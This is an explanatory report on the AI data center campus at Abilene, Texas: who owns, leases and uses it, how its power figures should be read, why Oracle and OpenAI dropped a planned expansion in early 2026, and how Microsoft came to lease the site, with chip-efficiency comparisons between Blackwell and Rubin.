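# Oracle and OpenAI's dropped expansion at Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's lease of the site (March 2026)

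## The Abilene campus: who owns it, who rents it and who uses it

One of the largest AI data centers in the United States is on the outskirts of Abilene, a West Texas city of about 125,000 people. The campus has eight buildings for chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trains and runs its models there. In mid-2025 OpenAI began discussing an expansion onto adjacent land with Oracle, the software and cloud-computing company that supplies its computers at Abilene, and Crusoe, the developer that constructs the buildings. In early March 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Insurance Journal, that the talks had collapsed. Three weeks later Microsoft took over the project (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*).

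OpenAI neither owns nor rents the existing campus, though news coverage often calls it OpenAI's. Several other companies have far more money invested in the site.

### Stargate

The campus is the flagship of Stargate, a program to build AI data centers that OpenAI and its partners announced on January 21, 2025. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years and to start deploying $100 billion immediately. Its first shareholders were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Microsoft, until then OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, joined as a technology partner but was not among the first shareholders. OpenAI planned to keep increasing its use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.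 OpenAI later also expressed the commitment as 10 gigawatts (GW), or 10,000 megawatts (MW), of data centers.

The Abilene project is privately funded, although President Trump was the first to announce it officially and Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), a press release from a law firm that worked on the campus, called Stargate a "federal government initiative". Very little of the money seems to have come through Stargate. The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Stargate had no financial part in the campus. By July 2025 OpenAI was using the name more loosely, for an "overarching AI infrastructure platform" that included its data center partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and others. Abilene was one of the oldest of the many separate deals grouped under that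 name, and construction there had begun seven months before the White House announcement.

### From bitcoin to eight buildings

The Abilene campus began in December 2021, when Lancium, a Houston energy technology company, won local approval for a data center campus on about 800 acres. According to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021), the campus was originally meant to host "Bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive applications". It would start at 200 MW and could expand past 1 GW. Lancium and its customers planned to invest $2.4 billion over 20 years and create 57 full-time jobs.

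Bitcoin mining suited West Texas because miners need little more than electricity and an internet connection, so they can set up next to remote wind and solar farms. They can also switch off within seconds when the grid runs short. Lancium's president, Ali Fenn, told CNBC (via NBC DFW) that in 2018 no other kind of customer fitted the company's plan. In April 2024, a scheduled cut in the reward for mining halved the industry's revenue, by JPMorgan's estimate. By then, AI companies had started looking for large amounts of power, which the miners already had. In June 2024 the city and county amended their agreements with Lancium to allow a bigger development (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2024). That summer Lancium and Crusoe presented a 200 MW data center for AI as the first phase of a 1.2 GW build-out. Crusoe had also worked in bitcoin, generating power for mining machines from gas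 that oil companies would otherwise burn off.

Crusoe started construction in June 2024. In October it brought in two investors, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, through a joint venture worth $3.4 billion. Crusoe (2024) described two buildings totalling 206 MW, already fully let on a long lease to a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant", meaning a very large cloud company. Data Center Dynamics noted that earlier reports had named Oracle as the tenant. Work on six more buildings began in March 2025, and in May the joint venture grew to $15 billion to pay for them. Crusoe (2025) expected these six to have power by mid-2026.

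Oracle delivered the first racks of chips in June 2025, and OpenAI was running early work on them by July. Accounts differ on when the second building opened. In a September fact sheet, Oracle (2025) counted only one building up and running. A week later, on September 30, Crusoe (2025) declared the first phase of the campus live and wrote that both its buildings had power within a year of groundbreaking. Epoch AI, a research group, dates the second building's start to around December 24 in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page it compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's date is more convincing because a September image still shows trucks and construction equipment beside that building, and a building can have power well before its computers are working.

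When the expansion talks ended in early March 2026, two of the eight buildings were in use. Epoch AI estimates that those two had as much computing capacity as 255,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. On March 24, Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from above, but their car parks were emptier than those of the working buildings, and Building 6 still had no chillers. The Associated Press was by then reporting that the remaining six would be completed at the end of 2026, about half a year later than Crusoe and Oracle had planned. Those six opened in stages over the following months.

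### What a megawatt figure measures

Companies state the size of a data center in megawatts, but they do not all measure the same thing. Total site power is everything the campus can draw for computers, cooling and lighting, plus the losses in transformers and cables. IT power is the part that reaches the computers, so it is the better guide to how much computing a site can do. Generating capacity is the most a power plant can produce, regardless of how much power the buildings beside it use.

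The first campus is usually described as 1.2 GW, which is its total site power. This matches the combined capacity of the two substations that Lancium planned to build there, one of 200 MW and one of 1 GW (Development Corporation of Abilene, 2025). Each of the eight buildings supplies its computers with 103 MW, for a total of 824 MW of IT power, or about 69 percent of 1.2 GW. Cooling, losses and any spare margin account for the other 376 MW.

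These measures are easy to confuse because Crusoe switched between them in its announcements. Its 206 MW for the first two buildings is twice 103, so it is IT power, while its 1.2 GW for all eight is total power. Dividing each figure by the number of buildings makes the later ones seem nearly 50 percent larger than the earlier ones (150 MW against 103), but their IT power is identical. Oracle counts in IT power. In September 2026 its chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said that six finished buildings amounted to 618 MW and 75 percent of the campus's capacity, which implies a total of 824 MW.

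The campus also has its own gas-fired power plant. Kirkland & Ellis gave its planned generating capacity as 300 MW, and O'Brien later reported 350 MW. The plant is "behind the meter", meaning its electricity reaches the customer without passing through the public grid. The grid is the main source of power at the first campus, and, according to Oracle's fact sheet, the gas turbines will serve as backup in the long run. Their 350 MW is therefore another way to supply part of the 1.2 GW demand, not an addition to it.

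### The chain of contracts

Lancium owns the land and is the master developer of the whole campus. It builds the substations and leases part of the ground to Crusoe. Lancium is a portfolio company of the investment firm Blackstone. In October 2025, it arranged a $350 million loan and a $250 million standby letter of credit to support the first 1.2 GW, according to *DC deals go short* (2026), an article in the project finance trade magazine PFI.

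The buildings belong to a joint venture of Blue Owl, Crusoe and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Blue Owl manages investment funds and is the main financial partner, Primary Digital advises and invests, and Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data center. Most of the construction money is borrowed. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that JPMorgan had provided most of the debt through two loans totaling $9.6 billion, and that the owners had put in about $5 billion in cash, according to a Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*. The joint venture and its advisers announced loans of nearly the same total, with $2.3 billion for the first two buildings (Kirkland & Ellis release) and $7.1 billion for the other six (CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*).

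Oracle is the tenant, with a 15-year lease according to the same Financial Times report. It also supplies the computing equipment, and planned to buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 Blackwell chips for about $40 billion. If that price is right, the chips cost more than twice as much as the buildings. Epoch AI's estimate for the entire campus is only $31.2 billion, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

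OpenAI uses the campus by buying computing power from Oracle's cloud service, and it owes no rent to the joint venture. Oracle alone holds the lease described in the Financial Times report, although PFI uses the common shorthand that the data center is "leased to OpenAI and Oracle".

OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle pays rent to the joint venture, which has to repay its loans from that rent. Lancium collects payment for the land.

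### Who loses if a company fails to deliver or pay

If OpenAI could no longer pay, Oracle would bear the loss, since it would still owe its rent and would be left with the chips. Oracle's *Annual Report* (2026) warns in general terms that if a key customer cannot pay, the company could be "locked into multi-year commitments" for space that brings in no matching revenue. Oracle collects prepayments under some contracts, but according to the report, these cannot remove the risk.

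Even customers that pay every bill may leave before Oracle's own leases end. Oracle's newer data center leases run for 15 to 19 years, but its customers usually sign for about five, according to CoStar News' *Oracle is on the hook for $248 billion in data center leases* (2025). Andrew Chang, an analyst at the rating agency S&P Global, told CoStar News that Oracle might find a replacement, "but maybe one that's not as desirable". The Reuters summary doesn't give the length of OpenAI's contract at the first campus. If it is also about five years, Oracle will have to renew the contract or find new customers for the remaining ten or so years of its 15-year lease.

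The size of this risk depends mostly on OpenAI's finances. Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2026) reported in February, in *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues*, that OpenAI had more than $1 trillion in obligations but only about $20 billion in revenue, and that Oracle already had about $100 billion of debt.

If a building is late, the joint venture is hurt first. Oracle's executives said in December 2025 that the company pays nothing for a data center until the developer hands it over complete, with its utilities working. Until then, the joint venture has to cover construction costs and interest without collecting rent. Oracle loses time because it cannot sell computing from an unfinished building, and OpenAI has to do without the computers.

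If Oracle itself stopped paying rent, the joint venture would be left with eight highly specialized buildings, more than $9 billion of loans and no tenant. That would also be a problem for the banks, so they have good reason to judge a project like this one by Oracle's ability to pay rent for 15 years. OpenAI's popularity with its users helps them little if Oracle can't pay.

### The 4.5-gigawatt agreement and the $300 billion contract

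On July 22, 2025, when the first chips at Abilene were already working, Oracle and OpenAI announced that Oracle would develop 4.5 GW of data centers for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) calls this capacity "additional" and adds it to the Abilene site to reach a total of more than 5 GW, so the first campus is not part of the 4.5 GW.

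In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion for 4.5 GW of computing capacity over about five years, starting in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*. OpenAI confirmed the agreement the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025). Two weeks later, OpenAI (2025) described the July agreement as a partnership that "exceeds $300 billion" over five years. The 4.5 GW and the $300 billion therefore refer to the same deal. The $300 billion doesn't indicate what OpenAI pays for the first campus, which it was using well before 2027.

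The $300 billion over five years averages $60 billion a year, three times the revenue Lichtenberg and Roytburg reported for OpenAI. The rating agency Moody's pointed to the risk Oracle faces in relying on large commitments from a few customers (Cyprus Mail, September 2025).

OpenAI and Oracle also named three places where the new capacity could go: Shackelford County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, and a site in the Midwest that turned out to be in Wisconsin. They also announced a "potential" 600 MW expansion near the first campus. OpenAI wrote that the three new sites and the expansion could together deliver more than 5.5 GW, but Oracle's fact sheet included the existing Abilene campus in that total. Oracle's version fits the other numbers better, since 4.5 GW plus the first campus's 1.2 GW makes 5.7 GW. If Oracle's version is right, the 600 MW would have counted toward the 4.5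 GW that Oracle had already agreed to supply to OpenAI, and Oracle could meet that obligation by building somewhere else. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report in March 2026 that the expansion was off and the 4.5 GW agreement remained on track.

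## The expansion plan and how it ended, mid-2025 to March 2026

### A plan for 2 gigawatts

In July 2025, Bloomberg's reporting on the 4.5 GW agreement revealed that Oracle wanted to expand the Abilene site. TechRepublic's *Oracle Will Build US Data Centres Supplying 4.5GW Compute*, citing Bloomberg, gave the target as about 2 GW, up from 1.2 GW. Oracle was also considering sites in Michigan, Wisconsin and Wyoming, and OpenAI was looking at New Mexico, Georgia, Ohio and Pennsylvania, according to The Standard's summary of the same reporting, *OpenAI to lease massive 45GW computing infrastructure from Oracle* (the title lacks a decimal point).

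Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI negotiated over the expansion for more than half a year. The contracts would probably have been structured like those for the first campus. OpenAI could therefore lose interest in the computers while Oracle still wanted the buildings, and this seems to have happened in early 2026.

On September 23, 2025, the companies publicly described the plan as a "potential" 600 MW expansion, separate from their firmer projects. The five new sites they announced that day, three for Oracle to develop and two for SoftBank, did not include it (OpenAI, 2025). The partners had reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states, and OpenAI wrote that it was still evaluating others. Oracle also called the expansion "potential" in its fact sheet, but further down it promised that the campus and "nearby expansion" would provide nearly 1,700 permanent jobs.

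The public figures for the expansion seem inconsistent, because growing from 1.2 GW to 2 GW takes 800 MW, not 600 MW. The most likely explanation is that 600 MW was IT power, meaning the power supplied to the computers, and 2 GW was total site power. Oracle had pushed OpenAI to take six more buildings at Abilene, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*. Six buildings of the same design as the first eight would have 618 MW of IT power and draw about 900 MW in total, bringing the site to 2.1 GW. This explanation fits all three numbers, but none of the companies has confirmed it.

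### Land clearing and a winter outage

Work on the expansion site began during the talks. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, a page that draws on satellite images and regulatory filings, dates the first land clearing to November 2, 2025. Clearing was still under way on January 15, 2026. No report from those months mentions a signed lease, and Bloomberg later wrote only of "tentative plans to lease" the site. Crusoe therefore seems to have started clearing the land expecting a tenant. The risk was modest, because clearing costs little compared with construction and any later tenant could use the cleared land.

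Early in 2026, winter weather affected some of the liquid cooling machinery at the first campus, and buildings went offline for days, according to people familiar with the incident whom Bloomberg cited in an article carried by Insurance Journal. The Abilene buildings cool their chips with liquid in a closed loop, and the chips cannot run for long without it. Only two buildings were in use at the time. If both went offline, as Bloomberg's plural suggests, OpenAI briefly lost all its computing at Abilene. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* says "several buildings" were affected, which is hard to reconcile with only two being in use.

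Nobody has reported that Oracle or OpenAI gave up the expansion because of the outage, and it isn't clear whether the outage came before or after OpenAI's decision. A tenant that has just lost its computers for days may well hesitate to rent more buildings from the same developer, though. Tom's Hardware came close to blaming the outage when it wrote that the companies dropped their plans after financing talks failed and winter weather disrupted the cooling. Bloomberg's sources said that reliability problems had strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe, but they attributed the complications in the negotiations to financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts.

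### OpenAI declined first, and Oracle followed

On Monday, March 9, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Oracle had made two separate decisions, while most news coverage described a single joint one. OpenAI had declined "several weeks ago" to expand its use of Abilene. A person who took part in the negotiations said that Oracle had then meant to go ahead without OpenAI and serve another AI company there, but gave up on this "last weekend".

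OpenAI refused "several weeks" before March 9, which puts the refusal in February or perhaps late January. The Information reported on Monday morning, March 9, that Oracle withdrew "last weekend," which could mean March 7 and 8 or February 28 and March 1. The earlier weekend is much more likely, because Bloomberg had reported on Friday, March 6 that both companies had decided against the lease and that Crusoe was already looking for another tenant.

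The later dates could be right if Bloomberg's sources were describing only the end of the plan for OpenAI, and Oracle's plan for another customer survived one more weekend, but that is hard to reconcile with Crusoe's search. By Friday Nvidia had paid Crusoe a deposit and was helping to court Meta, the owner of Facebook, which would make little sense if Oracle still expected to rent the buildings. Even if the earlier dates are right, the deposit and the approach to Meta either both happened within a week or began while Oracle was still interested.

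Other accounts also describe OpenAI as more reluctant than Oracle. The Decoder's report that Oracle had "pushed" OpenAI to take more buildings is consistent with this. The Information's version is weakest in its account of Oracle's plan for another customer, which comes from one unnamed person.

If that person was right, OpenAI's refusal does not fully explain why the expansion failed. Oracle knew for some weeks that OpenAI was out and still thought the buildings were worth having, until something else changed its mind or the deal with the other customer fell through. The two companies may therefore have had different reasons. The explanations that followed were a late power supply and newer chips on OpenAI's side, and lenders' limits on Oracle's.

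Stargate had no reported part in either decision. On February 23, around the time OpenAI was pulling out, The Information wrote that Stargate had no staff.

### March 6: Bloomberg's report and the first responses

On Friday, March 6, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had scrapped the expansion after long negotiations, and that Meta was considering the site instead. The article, *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026), cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

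Bloomberg also reported, in the text that Insurance Journal carried, that the existing campus was still under construction with several parts running, and that the 4.5 GW agreement remained on track. Oracle later made both points in its denials, although Bloomberg had already reported them.

Reuters followed the same day with Babu and Singh's *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports*. The article mostly summarized Bloomberg, but Reuters also had its own source, who said that one of the other campuses under construction would now supply the 600 MW. The source also confirmed that two of the eight buildings at the first campus were running and that the 4.5 GW plan was unaffected. This account supports the view that the 600 MW, about 13 percent of the 4.5 GW, had always been one possible part of that plan.

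OpenAI declined to comment before Bloomberg published its report. Afterward, Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, wrote on X that the company had considered expanding the site but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". O'Brien later reported that Katti also said OpenAI had more than half a dozen sites under development in the United States, including one with Oracle in Wisconsin.

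Katti's post is the strongest single piece of evidence that OpenAI was not going ahead with the expansion, because it came from a named executive responsible for the matter. It also matches the Reuters source's account of where the capacity went. The post is less helpful on the reasons, since Katti presented the outcome as OpenAI's free choice among sites and wrote nothing about financing, OpenAI's shifting forecasts or Oracle's intentions. Katti's word "considered" also understates more than half a year of negotiations and a public announcement, though the word "potential" in that announcement allowed for such a description.

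In statements for Bloomberg's article, Crusoe and Oracle both responded to the report that their relationship was strained. Crusoe said the two companies were "operating in lockstep" and could build faster than anyone else in the industry. Oracle said it was "very proud" of the relationship and of its progress in bringing capacity online. Neither company commented on the expansion. Crusoe was looking for a tenant, so it had an obvious reason to be careful.

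### March 9: "false and incorrect"

Over the weekend, some outlets misreported the end of the expansion as the end of the data center itself. Tom's Hardware, a computing news site, reported in a headline that OpenAI's "massive Stargate data center" was canceled. A few days later, it complained that Bloomberg, Reuters and the social media accounts repeating them had reduced a complicated decision to the word "canceled". That complaint was fair to the social media accounts but not to Bloomberg and Reuters, whose headlines both referred to plans to expand.

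On Monday Oracle responded on X, calling recent coverage of the Abilene site "false and incorrect". It made two numbered points, which Capacity's *Oracle denies it’s abandoned Texas AI data centre expansion* (2026) quoted almost in full. The first was that Oracle and Crusoe were working in lockstep, with two buildings fully operational and the rest of the campus on track. The second was that Oracle had "completed leasing for the additional 4.5GW" it had promised OpenAI. Oracle added that it continuously evaluates sites around the world to meet demand for its cloud service.

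The first point concerned the eight existing buildings and the second the 4.5 GW agreement. They were a justified reply to the claim that the whole data center was canceled, but they did not contradict Bloomberg, which had reported that construction was continuing and that the agreement was on track. Oracle did not mention the expansion lease. The one part of Bloomberg's article it disputed was the reported strain between itself and Crusoe, and it used the same phrase that Crusoe had given Bloomberg on Friday.

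Oracle's second point made Bloomberg's report more believable. If Oracle had leased all the space it needed for the 4.5 GW and had no lease on the expansion site, it was planning to meet its obligation to OpenAI without that site. Katti and the Reuters source had described the same outcome. The closing remark about evaluating sites is also consistent with it, since a company that evaluates many sites will reject some.

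Capacity nevertheless took the post as a denial that Oracle had abandoned the expansion, and put that in its headline. The mistake is understandable, because Oracle began the post with "false and incorrect" without specifying which reports or claims it meant, and the most prominent report of the previous three days was Bloomberg's.

Ed Ludlow, one of the three Bloomberg reporters on the article, replied on X soon afterward that Oracle and OpenAI "are not moving ahead with the planned expansion lease" and that the separate 4.5 GW agreement "remains on track", with further projects such as a site near Detroit. He introduced the passage with "From our story" and withdrew nothing, so the reply restated the article, although Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) called it a correction.

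### March 10: "on schedule"

Oracle posted again early on Tuesday. *Oracle Says Flagship Data Center Expansion On Track* (Malik, 2026) quotes the company as writing that its Abilene site "remains on schedule, with 200MW already operational" and that "[a]ny claim that the planned capacity at this site is delayed is inaccurate". The 200 MW matches the 206 MW of IT power in the two finished buildings, so Oracle was again writing about the first campus.

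Malik, writing for the investor site Stocktwits, read the post differently and reported that the expansion remained on track. The article also placed the entire 4.5 GW at Abilene, though the companies had never planned to put all of it there. The first error is understandable, because "planned capacity" is vague enough to be read as including the expansion. But if Oracle had meant that, the sentence would have contradicted Katti's post from four days earlier, and Oracle gave no sign of disagreeing with its own customer.

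Less than three weeks after the claim that the first campus was "on schedule," the Associated Press reported a completion date about half a year behind Oracle's original plan.

In the second post, Oracle also accused the media of "a fundamental misunderstanding of how AI data centers are built and operated" and wrote that its data centers could hold several generations of hardware from different vendors. According to Malik, CNBC had by then reported that OpenAI preferred to wait for newer Nvidia chips at other sites. Oracle appears to have been answering the suggestion that its buildings would be out of date by the time they opened, but it still did not mention the lease.

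Tom's Hardware suggested that Oracle replied so forcefully to reports it "could have simply declined to address" because shareholders had sued the company over its disclosures about the data center program. That seems plausible, but Oracle also had a more immediate reason. It was due to publish quarterly results after the market closed on Tuesday, and investors were already worried about its debt and its dependence on a few customers.

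### A forged insider account

While Oracle was denying the reports, a LinkedIn post seemed to confirm them. By March 9 a screenshot of the post, under the name Michael Su, was circulating on social media, and people sharing it described Su as affiliated with OpenAI or Crusoe. The technology writer Ed Zitron warned on Bluesky that it was "more than likely fake". Tom's Hardware listed Zitron's reasons: the profile's address read "michaelsermon", which did not match the name, no verifiable record showed Su working at any of the companies listed, and a deepfake scanner had flagged the post. The profile later disappeared.

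Tom's Hardware wrote that the post had been confirmed as fake but did not say who had confirmed it. The mismatched address and missing work history still make a forgery very likely. A forgery would not weaken the case that the expansion ended, because Bloomberg and Reuters had published before the post began to circulate, and Katti had written under his own name.

### The share price

Oracle's shares were rising on March 6 before Bloomberg's report, but closed down 1.2 percent at $152.96. CoreWeave, AMD and Nvidia, which also depend on data center construction, fell too. Bloomberg attributed the declines to its report. That several companies fell together suggests investors were thinking about overall demand for AI computing as well as the Abilene site.

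The drop was small compared with the losses Oracle's stock had taken long before investors heard about the expansion. The stock rose 5 percent in a day to $229.98 when Bloomberg reported on the 4.5 GW deal in July 2025, according to The Standard. It peaked at $328.33 on September 10. By March 2026 it had lost more than half of its peak value, Malik noted, amid plans to raise up to $50 billion in debt and equity during the year.

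Oracle's shares rose 2 percent in premarket trading on Tuesday, after the second post. Malik attributed the gain to Oracle's assurance that the expansion was on track, but Oracle had given no such assurance. Some buyers may have misread the post in the same way. Others may have been buying ahead of that evening's results, for which analysts expected revenue growth of nearly 20 percent, Oracle's fastest in three years. The gain therefore doesn't show whether investors thought Bloomberg was right.

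The next day The Information (2026) reported that Microsoft was in talks to lease the site "After Oracle Walked Away". Microsoft leased it later that month, which settled the question Oracle had left open.

### What the companies dropped, kept and never signed

Dropped:

- the plan for Oracle and OpenAI to enlarge Abilene from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW, which they had announced as a potential 600 MW expansion
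- Oracle's later plan, on The Information's account, to go ahead with the expansion for a different AI customer

Kept:

- all eight buildings of the first campus, with Oracle as tenant and OpenAI as user
- the agreement for Oracle to develop 4.5 GW for OpenAI, with the 600 MW now coming from another campus
- Crusoe's intention to build on the expansion site for whichever tenant it could find

Never signed:

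- a lease on the expansion site by Oracle or OpenAI

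## OpenAI's explanation: power a year away and newer chips

On March 9, The Information and CNBC reported a reason for OpenAI's refusal. Power for the expansion was about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be shipping Vera Rubin, the generation of AI chips after the Blackwell chips in the first campus. OpenAI wanted Rubin chips at other sites, in larger clusters (groups of chips connected closely enough to work on a single job).

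The Information called this "The Real Reason" in its headline. OpenAI didn't give this explanation on the record, and Katti's post mentioned neither power nor chips. The explanation also suits OpenAI, because a company waiting for better chips looks stronger than one that overestimated its needs or can't pay. But it fits Bloomberg's report that the talks dragged on partly over OpenAI's "changing needs".

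Other outlets repeated the story with small differences. The Decoder wrote that both companies had declined because the extra power would take at least a year, and that OpenAI would buy Rubin chips for a different data center. That explanation is incomplete for Oracle if, as The Information reported, it kept pursuing the site for another customer. In *Microsoft Steals a Stargate*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler summarized the reason in The Information's report as a preference for a site with only Rubin chips over one that mixed two generations.

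### A year's wait for power

None of these reports explains why the power would take a year, though Tom's Hardware blamed the grid. The first campus needs all 1.2 GW from its two substations, so the expansion would have required a new supply. Microsoft later chose to build a power plant on the site.

The estimate of a year looks slightly optimistic. On March 27, Crusoe (2026) said it expected to energize the first of Microsoft's buildings in mid-2027, about 15 months later. Epoch AI, relying on a regulatory filing, expects that building to start operating in September 2027 and the second in November. Microsoft's buildings are larger than the ones Oracle planned, so Oracle's might have opened earlier.

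A year is also a normal wait for a data center. At the first campus, about 16 months passed between the start of land clearing and the opening of the first building, by Epoch AI's dates. Crusoe began clearing the expansion site in November 2025, so at the same pace the first new building would have been ready around March 2027, about when the power was due. OpenAI might have had to wait just as long for the buildings as for the power, although The Decoder blamed "power supply delays" in its headline.

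### New chips every year

Nvidia now releases a new generation of AI chips, or a major upgrade, about once a year. According to Tom's Hardware, Rubin Ultra, an improved version of Rubin, is due in 2027 and the next generation, Feynman, in 2028. Large sites take longer to build. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Newer chips will therefore usually go on sale before a company finishes a site of that size.

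According to Siegler, if a company orders current chips when it starts building, they may be old by the time it installs them. If it waits, it doesn't know exactly what to build for, because Nvidia changes its systems considerably between generations. Lenders may also want the chips lined up as collateral before they finance the building. Siegler also quoted CNBC's harsher March 9 headline, "Oracle is building yesterday’s data centers with tomorrow’s debt".

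This happened at the first campus. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings there opened around November 1, 2026, with B300 chips, a later version of Blackwell. Rubin racks had been running on Oracle's own cloud since at least July, according to *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026). OpenAI took the Blackwell buildings anyway, but Oracle had planned that purchase in 2025, whereas OpenAI could still turn down the expansion site.

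### When Rubin shipped

When OpenAI declined the expansion, Rubin was not yet on sale. In February 2026, Nvidia had just sent customers their first samples and was promising production shipments in the second half of the year, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers*. On March 16, ten days after Bloomberg's report on Abilene, Nvidia (2026) announced that the platform's seven chips were in "full production", but customers still had to wait for finished systems.

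The later announcements are hard to reconcile. Around June, Nvidia expected production shipments to start in the fall, yet Mitchell reported on July 22 that four cloud companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, already had racks running. Those racks were probably early units. In late August, Nvidia (2026) described the platform as still "ramping into full production".

Sales are a better guide to when Rubin became available. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported in late August that shipments were beginning. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Rubin did bring in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. That was about 19 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter. Rubin therefore reached customers in large numbers between late July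 and late October 2026, as Nvidia had promised in February. The expansion could hardly have opened before March 2027, so OpenAI was right to expect Rubin to be available first.

But OpenAI already knew that Rubin was coming when it first showed interest in the expansion. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 GW of what Tom's Hardware calls "Rubin-class systems", and in the same month it named the Abilene expansion as a possible project. Rubin's arrival alone can't explain why OpenAI changed its mind over the following months. Perhaps the date for power slipped, or Oracle turned out to be offering only Blackwell, or OpenAI revised its view of what it needed. Bloomberg's reporting on OpenAI's shifting forecasts fits the last of these best. None of the reports gives the date OpenAI learned how long the power would take.

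### Blackwell and Rubin compared

When a site has a fixed supply of power, the most useful way to compare two chips is by how much computing each provides per megawatt. Epoch AI has estimates for both parts of Abilene. It measures computing in H100-equivalents, which are a site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI training, divided by that of one H100. The last three rows of the table were calculated by dividing figures in the other rows.

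| | First campus | Expansion site (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | Blackwell (B200 and B300) | Rubin |
| IT power | 824 MW | 672 MW |
| Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | 1,019,000 | 1,481,000 |
| Capital cost | $31.2 billion | $25.5 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 1,240 | about 2,200 |
| Cost per megawatt | about $38 million | about $38 million |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $30,600 | about $17,200 |

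On these estimates, the expansion site would have 45 percent more computing capacity than the first campus while using 18 percent less power. Rubin provides about 78 percent more computing capacity per megawatt.

Assuming 618 MW of IT power, the six extra buildings Oracle wanted would have provided about 764,000 H100-equivalents with Blackwell chips or about 1.36 million with Rubin chips. The difference of roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents is more than twice the capacity of the two buildings OpenAI was using at Abilene when it declined the expansion.

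The gain of 78 percent is plausible. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. The first building at Abilene and the first on the expansion site are due to open about two years apart, and at that rate efficiency would improve by 96 percent in two years.

The costs are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power for every data center, whatever chips it holds, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. The cost per megawatt is therefore the same at both sites. The lower cost per H100-equivalent in the table comes only from the efficiency gain and doesn't show that Rubin is cheap.

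Still, under the same model, Rubin equipment would have to cost a little more than twice what Epoch AI assumes before Blackwell became the better buy. A gigawatt of Rubin provides 1.78 times as much computing as a gigawatt of Blackwell, so it could cost up to about $68 billion before losing its advantage. After $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities, that leaves about $56 billion for equipment. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time, so a doubling in one generation would be unusual.

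Nvidia claims much larger gains for Rubin, and Tom's Hardware repeated its figures without naming Nvidia as the source: about one-tenth of Blackwell's cost per token (a word or piece of a word that a model processes), five times its performance in running finished models, and a quarter as many chips to train mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. These figures are for particular workloads, and a chip-to-chip comparison leaves out the extra power that each Rubin chip draws. Epoch AI's comparison in 8-bit arithmetic may understate what Rubin can do for OpenAI's users, because companies often run finished models in 4-bit formats. For a site that is short of power, Epoch AI's 78 percent is the more cautious estimate, and it is large enough to make OpenAI's preference reasonable.

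Tom's Hardware went too far in writing that more Blackwell capacity at Abilene "just doesn’t make sense commercially", because old chips still earn money. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen 20 percent since the start of the year, and those of the even older A100 nearly 15 percent, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*. Nvidia benefits when customers believe its chips hold their value, but rents would be unlikely to rise if companies had no use for older hardware. At a low enough price, Blackwell chips in 2027 could still have been a good deal for OpenAI.

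### Why one large cluster may be worth more than two

CNBC also reported a preference for larger clusters, which matters mainly for training. A company trains a large model by dividing the work among many thousands of chips. The chips have to combine their results after each step before starting the next, so the slowest chip or connection delays the rest. Short cables carry this traffic quickly within one site, but connections between distant sites are slower and have less capacity. A company can still train one model across several sites if it exchanges results less often or pays for very high-capacity links. Two separate clusters may therefore be less useful for training than a single cluster of the same total size.

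Running a finished model, unlike training one, takes only a few chips per request, and separate sites can handle separate requests. If OpenAI wanted the 600 MW mostly to serve ChatGPT users, the size of the cluster would have mattered little.

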